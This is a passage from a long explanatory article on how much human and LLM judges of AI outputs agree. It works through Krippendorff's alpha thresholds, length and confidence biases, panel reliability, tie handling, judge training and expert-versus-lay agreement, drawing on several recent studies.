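| Does the answer state the claim? | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Is the claim stated, contradicted or not addressed? | 0.667 | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.59 |

The company's minimums are Krippendorff's two boundaries, but it applied 0.667 when the judges had more labels to choose from, whereas Krippendorff allows it when the conclusions are tentative. The difference did not matter here, because both intervals lie entirely below 0.667. All three experts labelled answers to 22 questions, which gave 154 claims, enough to show that the low figures were not just sampling error. Alpha varied widely by subject, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

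Dorm and Vesterbacka concluded that they could not call either the LLM judge or a second model tested in the same role adequate. Other results would have supported a more favourable verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the experts' majority on 90% of the claims that had one. Its kappa with each expert averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. Both models also got the best possible score on a test of whether a model agrees with each expert as well as the other experts do. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that this test gets easier the more the experts disagree, and describe the results as alignment with "a noisy panel".

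The company kept its main finding despite missing the minimum. The abstract reports the ten-point gain, which comes from the LLM judge that the researchers declined to call adequate. They say that the experts' labels confirm the direction of the gain but that its size depends on the LLM judge. The experts' labels do show a large gain on the 22 questions, but that sample contained unusually many questions on which the LLM judge had also found a large gap. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate a gain of 15.5 points across all 179 questions. The interval runs from −1.9 to 33.0, which includes zero, so the experts' labels only weakly confirm the gain.

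The company reports no minimum level of agreement for another part of the evaluation, in which experts rated the relevance of search results from Redpine and from PubMed, a free database of medical research. Two experts rated the same 246 results, and their weighted kappa was 0.59. Dorm and Vesterbacka call this agreement moderate, the same word they use for the alphas of 0.53 and 0.49. But no rule required them to withhold a conclusion here, and they report that 75.2% of Redpine's top results were relevant, compared with 39.8% of PubMed's.

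## What an alpha of 0.8 does and does not establish

Redpine's experts fell well short of 0.8, so the company withheld a verdict on its LLM judge. An alpha of 0.8 would have suggested only that another expert with the same background and instructions would probably label similar answers similarly. At that level, when judges choose between two outputs and the labels are shuffled, a new judge from the same pool should agree with an earlier one about nine times in ten.

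An alpha of 0.8 does not by itself prove that the data are good enough to use or that the judges are right, and a much lower alpha does not by itself prove that a study failed, though people often draw such conclusions.

### Random and patterned disagreement

Krippendorff's thresholds come from research on correlations between variables, but people now mostly use labelled data to train and test models. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, asked whether 0.8 is a sensible requirement for that purpose. They ran a simulation because they would not have known the correct labels for real data.

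A program generated 3,000 samples, each with one feature and one correct label out of five. The researchers changed some of the labels to simulate an annotator who makes mistakes, then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the samples to predict the annotator's labels from the feature. They tested the network on the other 1,000 samples, once against the annotator's labels, which is the only test a real project can run, and once against the correct labels.

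When the mistakes were random, the network mostly did not learn them, even at very low levels of agreement, because they contained no pattern. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the imitation person's labels, because the latter counted its correct answers as errors wherever the person had made a mistake.

The results changed when the simulated annotator used the rarest label too often. The network learned this bias along with the real relationship between the feature and the label, and the first test counted the repeated bias as correct. The network's measured score was therefore higher than its true score whenever agreement fell below a threshold, which depended on the strength of that relationship.

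| Relationship between feature and label | Agreement below which the measured score was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | Within the range that researchers commonly tolerate |
| Weak | Can be above 0.8 |

Reidsma and Carletta measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and report that using alpha instead makes little difference. They tested only one kind of pattern, and real judges make a mixture of random and patterned mistakes, so the exact levels won't apply to other data.

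Patterned mistakes can distort a comparison of AI systems in a similar way. Suppose two judges compare a brief system with a wordy one on 100 items, and each system has the better output on 50. The first judge makes no mistakes and the second makes ten. If the mistakes are random, about five go each way, and each system still wins about half of the judgements. If the second judge wrongly picks the wordy output all ten times, the wordy system wins 55% of the judgements. The judges agree on 90 items in both cases, so alpha with shuffled labels is 0.80 in both.

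Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two judges disagreed and testing whether one judge's label predicts the other's. This doesn't work when there are only two options, because every disagreement pairs an A with a B. Researchers can instead count how often each judge chose the longer output, or a particular system's output, on those items. In the example, the count would be about five to five if the mistakes were random, but it is ten to none with the patterned mistakes.

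*BAIT* (2026) tested whether language models can find wording in news stories that may bias readers. Two people read the same 50 articles. One marked negativity bias in 24 of them and the other in 11, so the first marked at least 13 articles that the second did not. They apparently had different ideas of how negative an article must be to count.

### Preferences that judges share

Judges with the same bias can reach an alpha of 0.8 without detecting quality. Suppose length is unrelated to quality in a set of items, and each judge picks the longer output 95% of the time. Two judges then match on 90.5% of items, and alpha is 0.81, but each judge picks the better output only half the time.

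In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pairs of answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so they could have been responding to quality or length.

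To separate quality from length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the average of the two win rates, 57.0%, is the excellent answers' win rate with length balanced out, and half the difference between the two rates, 13.3 points, is the effect of length. Length would then account for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over 50%. The remaining 7 points have a confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2.

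Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions and the rewritten answers may have been more useful than the originals. In the original pairs, the size of the length gap made little difference to how often the lawyers chose the higher-quality answer. They chose it 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more). Yang and colleagues could not test whether length raised agreement, because two lawyers almost never saw the same pair of answers. Still, the experiment shows that experienced professionals can share a preference strong enough to reverse a result.

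A confident tone has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers who had not seen those instructions to mark factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed some errors in every kind of answer, but missed more in assertive ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

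In an earlier round with a similar set-up, the crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. The crowdworkers had also passed attention checks more than 97% of the time, so carelessness probably does not explain the errors they missed. The size of the effect today is uncertain because the models date from 2023 and the researchers who suspected the bias also supplied the standard for measuring it.

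Agreement is better evidence of correctness when judges can look up the answer. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two people classified the ways in which scientific papers misreport the work they cite, such as giving a wrong number or stating the opposite of a finding. A machine-learning expert reviewed the labels they agreed on and found that almost all were correct. Their kappa on one set of 15 citations was 0.763, so agreed labels can be accurate even when overall agreement is below 0.8. Two people who each check a number against its source are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the lawyers had no source they could check to see which answer was better.

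### What a low alpha still allows

A simple model shows how much researchers can learn when judges often disagree. Assume that one output in each pair is better, that every judge picks it with the same probability *p*, and that judges make mistakes independently. The labels are shuffled, so A and B are equally common. Two judges match when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Since alpha is twice the raw agreement minus 1,

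$$\alpha = 2\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.8 therefore implies that each judge is right about 95% of the time.

Agreement was lower in the human study in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Three people graded the documents that two search systems had ranked highest for a query, and the researchers worked out from each person's grades which system that person preferred. Any two people preferred the same system in 72.1% of cases, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. If alpha is 0.42, the model implies that each judge is right 82% of the time. The majority of a panel of three is then right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 92%.

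Mistakes also pull win rates towards 50%. If a system has the better output on a share *w* of items, judges choose it when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. Its apparent win rate is

$$wp + (1-w)(1-p) = 0.5 + (w-0.5)\sqrt{\alpha}$$

When alpha is 0.42, a system with a true win rate of 70% appears to win 63% of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of items a study needs, with one judgement per item, to have an 80% chance of finding that this system's win rate differs significantly from 50%.

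| Alpha | One judge is right | A majority of three is right | Apparent win rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% | 99% | 68% | 59 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 96% | 65% | 80 |
| 0.42 | 82% | 92% | 63% | 115 |
| 0.20 | 72% | 81% | 59% | 243 |

A study with an alpha of 0.42 therefore needs about twice as many items as one with an alpha of 0.80. At two minutes per judgement, the work takes about four hours instead of two. The low alpha makes individual verdicts less dependable, but under these assumptions it is not a reason to discard the comparison.

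Under the same model, agreement between people is a poor upper limit for an AI system. When alpha is 0.42, two judges match on 71% of items, but a perfect judge would match each of them on 82%. *BAIT*, however, treats the agreement between its two annotators as the practical ceiling for its task. James reports that Richie and colleagues also argue against treating agreement as a hard limit on performance.

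### Where the model fails

Some items are harder than others. Suppose judges are always right on 42% of items and toss a coin on the other 58%. Alpha is again 0.42, but each judge is right on only 71% of items. Taking the majority of three judges doesn't improve this, because on the hard items the majority is also right half the time. If the system is equally good on easy and hard items, its true win rate of 70% now appears as 58%, and the study needs about 276 items to detect the difference from 50%.

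Real items probably fall between these extremes. For equally good judges who make independent mistakes, an alpha of 0.42 means that the majority of three is right somewhere between 71% and 92% of the time. Researchers can't narrow this range with three judges per item, because the panel would be unanimous on about 56% of items at either extreme. With five judges, it would be unanimous on 38% of items if all are equally hard, and on 46% if judges know some answers and guess the rest. Sending a few hundred items to five judges would be enough to tell the two extremes apart.

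Judges may also make mistakes that favour one system. The apparent win rate can then fall on the wrong side of 50%, as it may have done when the lawyers judged the lengthened answers. Judging more items makes such a result look more certain but does not make it more accurate.

A different problem arises when each judge favours a different system, as in the emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat. The models in 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly under the usual statistical test, which does not account for the possibility that other raters would have different tastes. No pair did under a test that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters. Rating more sentences would not have helped, because it averages out slips on individual sentences but not a rater's liking for one model's style.

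Length also affected the overall ranking. The average number of emojis explained 78.7% of the variation between the models' average scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only strings with the same number of emojis, the model ranked sixth of eight overall came first.

Some items may have no better output. If judges disagree only because some want a long answer about necklaces and others want a short one, *p* is the chance that a judge agrees with most of the pool, and a win rate measures popularity.

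### Single judgements and panel verdicts

A majority vote of three judges is usually right more often than one judge, so it should also be more reliable. But researchers often report only the alpha for single judgements, even when they use nothing but averages or majority votes. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) proposes a separate measure for this situation. Researchers take two panels of *k* judges, combine each panel's answers into one verdict per item, and calculate agreement between the two sets of verdicts in the usual way.

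Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had scored for similarity of meaning. Researchers who use the list rely on the average of 13 people's scores. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new scores for every pair in each of two rounds. Alpha between the rounds was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for averages of 13.

Researchers don't have to repeat a whole study to estimate the reliability of an average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts it from *R*₁, the reliability of a single rating:

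$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Strictly, the formula applies to intraclass correlation, which is usually close to interval alpha. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one person's grade. For the average of three people's grades, the formula gives 0.80, and the paper reports 0.802, with an interval of 0.778 to 0.823. The single grades therefore fall below Krippendorff's lower limit, while the averages just reach 0.8. The 0.802 figure is the right one for the study's own analyses of average grades, but 0.571 is the relevant figure for anyone planning to have one person grade each document.

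Adding enough judges will raise almost any panel's reliability to 0.8. By the same formula, a single-judge alpha of 0.10 becomes 0.80 for a panel of 36, although any two of the judges barely agree. Wong and Paritosh expect some readers to be uneasy about improving reliability by adding judges instead of writing better instructions. They recommend reporting both the single-judge figure, which describes the judging process, and the panel figure, which describes the data that people will use. They leave open whether the customary thresholds should apply to panels.

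The formula also doesn't cover majority votes, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent that does. The single-judge alpha isn't enough to calculate the alpha of majorities. In the two extremes described above, when single judges have an alpha of 0.42, majorities from two panels of three have an alpha of 0.70 if all items are equally hard, but still 0.42 if judges know some answers and guess the rest. A study that relies on majority verdicts could send a sample of items to six judges, split the judges at random into two panels of three and measure how often the majorities match.

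Combining answers removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers for coherence and three other qualities. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.04, and it was below 0.08 for every quality.

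The panels can't both have been good measures of coherence. The experts' ratings depended noticeably on which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article being summarized and not noticeably on the system. Narayanan does not conclude that either panel was right. The experts' alpha of 0.71 is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a second round in which they could see one another's earlier scores. Their first-round alpha was 0.41, lower than the 0.49 of the crowdworkers, who worked separately. A team that had hired only one of these panels would have seen a respectable alpha and no sign of a problem.

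### Comparing two groups of judges

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose assessing reliability against a second group of judges instead of a fixed cut-off. They consider cut-offs such as 0.6 unreasonable for subjective tasks with judges from varied backgrounds. A low alpha could mean that the instructions are poor, the question is ambiguous or the judges are unqualified, and researchers can't tell which from alpha alone. When a second group judges the same items, researchers can see what changes with the judges.

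The method first measures agreement within each group. It then measures agreement between the groups in the same way, using only pairs made up of one judgement from each group. Disagreement within the groups limits agreement between them, so the researchers divide the between-group figure by the square root of the product of the two within-group figures. A result near 1 means the groups' average answers follow the same pattern, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated.

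Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgements of the emotions that faces express in videos. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos with the same form.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
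| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

A researcher using a cut-off of 0.6 would accept Kuala Lumpur's judgements of contentment and reject both cities' judgements of sadness, even though, of the two, only the sadness judgements carried over from one city to the other. Agreement on contemplation was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur and 0.05 in Mexico City, so even agreement well above Krippendorff's lower limit may hold for only one group of people.

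In a comparison of AI outputs, the second group could be people the researchers have particular reason to trust. Wong and colleagues suggest having them judge a random subset of the items. If crowdworkers agree with one another much more than the trusted group does, they may be colluding or following oversimplified instructions. If the crowdworkers agree much less, the instructions may be unclear, or the crowdworkers may be more varied.

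This is more informative than a cut-off, but the second group costs money, and there is no accepted minimum for the adjusted figure. That figure is also unstable when agreement within the groups is low, because calculating it then means dividing by a small number. The result for awe is therefore less certain than the result for sadness. Comparing the groups also can't reveal a bias they share, such as a preference for longer answers.

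### When disagreement is information

James describes a growing body of work that treats disagreement as evidence that an item is ambiguous or that people's values differ, rather than as a defect. On this view, reducing three votes to a majority discards information, so a dataset should keep every vote. A reward model trained on such data could in principle learn that people are divided over the necklace answers, although the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every judge's choice did not become less decisive.

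Wong and colleagues accept that many tasks are ambiguous, but argue that researchers should adapt reliability measures instead of abandoning them. Without such measures, a team can pass off any poor data as diverse opinion. Some disagreement is just people wavering. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often reversed their slight preferences a few days later.

One panel's split vote is also weak evidence of how divided people are. If the judge pool is evenly divided, a panel of three splits two to one 75% of the time. If 90% of the pool prefers the same output, the panel still splits 27% of the time. To show that an item divides people, researchers need more judges or a second panel that divides in the same way. The awe judgements probably pass this test, even though agreement within each city was only 0.12. The videos that more people in Mexico City saw as showing awe tended to be the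 ones that more people in Budapest saw that way too.

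## How much human judges of AI outputs agree, and what changes the figure

In recent studies, two people choosing between the same two AI outputs have usually picked the same one 60% to 75% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If the first and second outputs are each chosen about half the time across all comparisons, these rates correspond to an alpha between 0.2 and 0.5, well below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggests for drawing tentative conclusions.

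The research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* are near the top of this range. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) played recordings to 13 people, who chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of how the speaker sounded. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

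Two other studies used rankings. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians rank four AI-written counselling dialogues. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had experts rank three systems' answers to computer science questions, then converted each ranking into three pairwise verdicts.

| Outputs | Judges | Items | Response | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
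|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 3 per pair, from 16 experts | 5,651 pairs | Forced choice | 71.4% | Fleiss's kappa 0.43 |
| Speech captions | 13 listeners | 100 pairs | Forced choice | 67.3% | Alpha 0.35 |
| Chatbot replies | 3 per pair, from 300 crowdworkers | 1,000 pairs | Forced choice | About 63%, inferred from alpha | Alpha 0.25 |
| Computer science answers | 2 per pair, from 5 experts | 600 pairs | Ranking, ties allowed | 55.0% | Not reported |
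| Counselling dialogues | 2 per set, from 4 clinicians | 100 sets of four | Ranking from 1 to 4 | Not reported | Ordinal alpha 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the quality |

Agreement was similar in early preference data. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement with the crowdworkers who labelled a collection of chatbot replies, which de Langis and colleagues later reused.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

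The clinicians had an alpha of about 0.70, compared with 0.43 for research reports, but their task was easier. Ordinal alpha counts near misses as partial agreement, and one dialogue in each set was very easy to rank. That dialogue came from an earlier dataset, MAGneT, whose average rank was between 3.97 and 3.99 out of 4 on every quality the clinicians ranked.

Suppose two judges always put the same dialogue last but rank the other three at random. Every rank is equally common, so ordinal alpha depends on the squared differences between ranks. If ranks from 1 to 4 are paired at random, these differences average 2.5. For the two judges, the average is 0 for the last dialogue and 4/3 for each of the others, or 1 across all four. Therefore

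$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.60$$

Judges who agree only on which dialogue is worst can still reach an alpha of 0.60. The same calculation, run backwards from the clinicians' 0.70, suggests that their alpha for the order of the other three dialogues was only about 0.25, which means they picked the same winner in roughly 60% of those pairs. All four clinicians are also co-authors of the paper, which introduced the dataset they ranked first, so another group of clinicians might agree less.

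The agreement figures from the three forced-choice studies are on the same scale, but the researchers selected pairs differently. The report study kept the two best candidate reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner would have been less useful for training. Chandra and colleagues deliberately included many pairs of captions that LLM judges had scored almost equally. De Langis and colleagues took a random sample from the older collection and left out the longest texts. Differences in agreement between the studies therefore partly reflect how hard the pairs were to judge.

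### How different the systems are

Judges should agree more when one system is much better than the other. Hwang and colleagues checked this by using the experts' overall ranking to choose subsets of their six systems, then recalculating agreement for each subset. An LLM judge had scored the same answers, so they could also see how often it agreed with the experts.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and LLM judge |
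|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| First and second | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| First, second and third | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| First, third and last | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| First and last | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Experts agreed 18 points more often about the first and last systems than about all six, but the evidence is weaker than that gap suggests. Agreement was no lower for the two closest systems than for all six. The 600 pairs were also split across 15 match-ups, about 40 each, so the agreement figure for the closest two systems or the most distinct two could be off by around 15 points. And the researchers identified the most distinct systems from the same experts' votes, which tends to exaggerate the experts' agreement about them. The LLM judge's results are more convincing because its agreement with the experts differed by 40 points between the closest and most distinct systems.

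The number of systems compared seems to affect agreement less than how much the systems differ. Hwang and colleagues list agreement figures from similar evaluations, and the highest, a kappa of 0.87, comes from the evaluation with the most systems (seven).

The speech captions show the same pattern. Chandra and colleagues sorted their pairs into five groups by the gap between the scores a panel of LLM judges gave the two captions. The panel's choice matched the listeners' majority on 73.3% of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and the rate rose with each group to 93.3% for those with the largest. The first and last groups had only 15 pairs each, so they differ by just three matches, but the steady rise makes a fluke less likely.

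The pairs also varied in difficulty. All 13 listeners chose the same caption on 11 of the 100 pairs, and they split fairly evenly on 45. If every pair had been equally hard, raw agreement of 67.3% would imply only about five unanimous pairs. The overall figure therefore averages easy and hard pairs, and including more near-ties lowered it. The researchers had a good reason to include them, since LLM judges are most likely to make mistakes on near-ties.

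### How researchers count ties

Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement between experts, counting it as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They say half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but it could reach at most 77.5%. The experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit would add only 22.5 points even if every disagreement involved a tie. The researchers probably gave full credit, in which case the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

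The same verdicts can therefore yield 55% agreement under the strict rule or 83% under the lenient one. The lenient rule also produces more matches by chance, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better. If A, B and "tie" were equally common, randomly paired answers would match 33% of the time under the strict rule and 78% under the lenient one. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one would then lower chance-corrected agreement from about 0.33 to 0.23. If only a fifth of the answers were ties, the same switch would raise it from 0.30 to 0.47.

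The report study avoided the problem by forcing a choice. In a pilot, its researchers had found that ties collected on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. But judges who see no difference between two outputs then have to guess, and two of them will match half the time. If each could instead declare a tie, and did so with probability *u* and otherwise guessed, they would match with probability

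$$u^2 + \frac{(1-u)^2}{2}$$

Suppose two judges independently compare evenly matched outputs, and each picks a side at random unless they declare a tie. Without a tie button, they would match half the time. If each declared ties on half of the pairs, they would match 37.5% of the time, and if each did so on 90% of them, they would match 81.5% of the time. A tie button therefore raises raw agreement on such pairs if judges use it consistently, on more than two thirds of them, and lowers it if they use it on fewer.

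### Subject matter

The report study also gives good evidence on how subject matter affects agreement, because it used the same pool of experts and the same instructions for every subject. Kappa was 0.35 for arts, 0.37 for daily life, 0.48 for science and technology, and 0.50 for law. Raw agreement between two experts was about 67% on the arts pairs and 75% on the law pairs. The researchers attribute the differences to some subjects being easier to verify. For example, a reader can look up what a statute requires but not which account of a painting is more illuminating.

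Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap between subjects. The 95% interval for all 5,651 pairs is 0.412 to 0.444, and a subject with 500 pairs would have a margin of about ±0.05. Another explanation is harder to rule out: the two reports on a legal question may have differed more in quality than the two on an artistic one. Testing this would require comparing pairs from each subject with similar differences in quality.

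### Choosing an output or scoring it

Researchers can also ask judges to score each output separately. Some judges then score more generously than others, as in the emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat, a difference that doesn't arise when judges choose between two outputs.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared ratings with pairwise judgments, using the same judges, material and questions for both. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, not AI outputs, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

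The researchers turned both sets of answers into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. With *m* judges, the average correlation between two judges' rankings is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

For five experts, this gives about 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for scores. Choices did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

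Differences in how generously the experts scored can't explain this gap, because they don't affect rankings. Two features of the design favoured choices over scores. A five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, and each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons on each quality, so a slip in one comparison mattered less than a slip in a score. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation. In the main study, however, the experts made about 12 times as many choices (45,900) as scores (3,750). *W* also measures agreement between rankings built from many choices, so these figures don't show how often two experts agreed on a single pair.

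Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result from machine translation, where Song and colleagues found in 2025 that judges agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. That comparison is a little different, since those judges were marking errors instead of giving scores.

A 2025 study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, cited by De Langis and colleagues, found that preferences and ratings were about equally reliable. The two methods may also measure different things. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings conflicted on a substantial share of items even when the same people gave both. Judges seem more likely to agree when they choose between outputs than when they score them, but the gain may be small. Researchers still need scores if they want to know how good an output is, and not only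 whether it beats another.

### Instructions and training

Some disagreement arises because judges give weight to different qualities. In a second part of their study, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate each answer on specific qualities and then rank the answers overall. One expert's rankings mostly followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed their ratings of relevance and how well the citations supported the claims.

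Instructions can settle such differences. When qualities conflicted, experts in the report study had to put answering the question first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. They had to read both reports in full before comparing them, and were told not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations.

Before starting, each expert judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of them. During the work, one pair in 20 had a known answer, and the researchers paused and retrained anyone who fell below 80% on these. They also reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. The paper gives no agreement figure from before the training, so it is unclear how much these steps contributed to the final kappa of 0.43.

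Some of these steps may select people who already agree instead of helping people to agree. The study's experts matched one another 71.4% of the time. An expert who matched the researchers at that rate would pass a 20-pair test only about 28% of the time. Either the practice pairs were easier than the real ones, or the test mainly admitted people who shared the researchers' taste.

Asking judges to read more carefully may not raise agreement much. De Langis and colleagues recorded what each judge read, and in what order, by blurring the chatbot replies so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Judges who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. But people most often re-read the reply they then chose, so this may have been a final check after an easy decision. Judges who went back and forth between the two replies disagreed more often. Those who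 disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, but covered about as much of the text. These patterns suggest that difficult pairs cause both hesitation and disagreement, in which case telling everyone to re-read would change little.

Having judges examine the same claims is a more promising way to raise agreement. When Hwang and colleagues first had experts check citations, each expert and the LLM judge chose separately which claims to examine. The experts and the LLM judge agreed on which answer had better-supported claims in 53% to 63% of comparisons. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked claims that the LLM judge had also checked, and agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. Part of the increase may come from using different people and from asking a yes-or-no question, which produces more matches by chance.

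### Better measurement or a shared habit

Training can raise agreement by teaching judges to notice quality or by teaching them a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Researchers can tell which happened by including pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For example, they could take good answers, add a factual error to a copy of each, and adjust the lengths so that the correct answer is shorter in half of the pairs and longer in the rest.

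Suppose judges pick the correct answer 75% of the time before training. One course teaches them to check facts, and they then pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Another teaches them that good answers are concise, and they then pick the shorter answer 90% of the time.

| Judges | Two judges agree | Correct answer chosen when it is shorter | Correct answer chosen when it is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
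| Before training | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Taught to check facts | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Taught to prefer concise answers | 82% | 90% | 10% |

Both courses raise alpha from 0.25 to 0.64. Their results differ only on pairs in which the correct answer is longer, so both would pass a test made up of pairs in which it is shorter.

The planted known-answer pairs also have to be new to the judges. The report study took its planted pairs from the practice set, so an expert could pass by remembering the researchers' verdicts. If the same people write the training and the planted pairs, they may also build their own habits into both.

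Wong and colleagues propose comparing two groups of judges, and this comparison can also test the training. Two people would each train one group from the same written guidelines. If agreement is then much higher within the groups than between them, each trainer has passed on something that isn't in the guidelines. This check would not detect a bad rule in the guidelines.

Judges' stated reasons can help researchers find such a rule. The report study required judges to explain each choice in at least one sentence, and researchers could count how often "shorter" or "better formatted" appears before and after training. Judges may not mention a habit they are unaware of, though, so the absence of such reasons is only weak evidence that they follow no such rule.

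Questions of taste may have no correct answer, so researchers may not be able to check trained judges by planting items with known answers. They can instead ask many untrained people from the intended audience to judge some of the same items. If training has only reduced careless mistakes, most trained judges should nearly always choose the output that most of the audience prefers. But if the judges favour short answers after training where most readers want long ones, they agree more because they are applying a standard that most readers don't share.

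## How the judges' expertise affects agreement

Experts may judge outputs by a standard that most readers don't share. Hiring them raises three separate questions: whether they agree with one another more than lay judges do, whether they choose different outputs, and whether their choices are more accurate.

### Agreement among experts

Experts agreed far more than lay readers in a study of literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people and AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared the same pairs of one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which. On writing quality, Fleiss's kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for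 the general readers. These values imply that two experts picked the same excerpt 70% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers labelled the choices, and two general readers about 55% of the time.

Experts also agreed with each other more than lay raters did, by a similar margin, when judging chatbot replies to people in distress. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters scored how far each reply comforted the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own interpretation. But experts did not agree more in SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Narayanan examined.

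| What people judged | Agreement among experts | Agreement among lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality of excerpts | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness of excerpts to an author's style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Comfort in chatbot replies | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Another interpretation in chatbot replies | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Endorsement in chatbot replies | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Coherence of news summaries, first round | 0.41 | 0.49 |

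The rows on excerpts give Fleiss's kappa, and the last row gives alpha. For the chatbot replies, the experts' figures are weighted kappas and the lay raters' are intraclass correlations, two measures that usually give similar values. The experts' figures are very uncertain because they come from two experts scoring 60 replies. The interval for their agreement on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

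Agreement within one expert panel can vary widely depending on which quality the experts rate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that SummEval's experts had an alpha of 0.798 for consistency with the article, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. These figures are probably too high, since the experts revised their scores after seeing one another's.

Experts can also disagree often. Redpine's three experts had an alpha of only 0.53. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced them, and two experts chose the same report 58% of the time. That study had only ten pairs of reports, so the true rate could be quite different.

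### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

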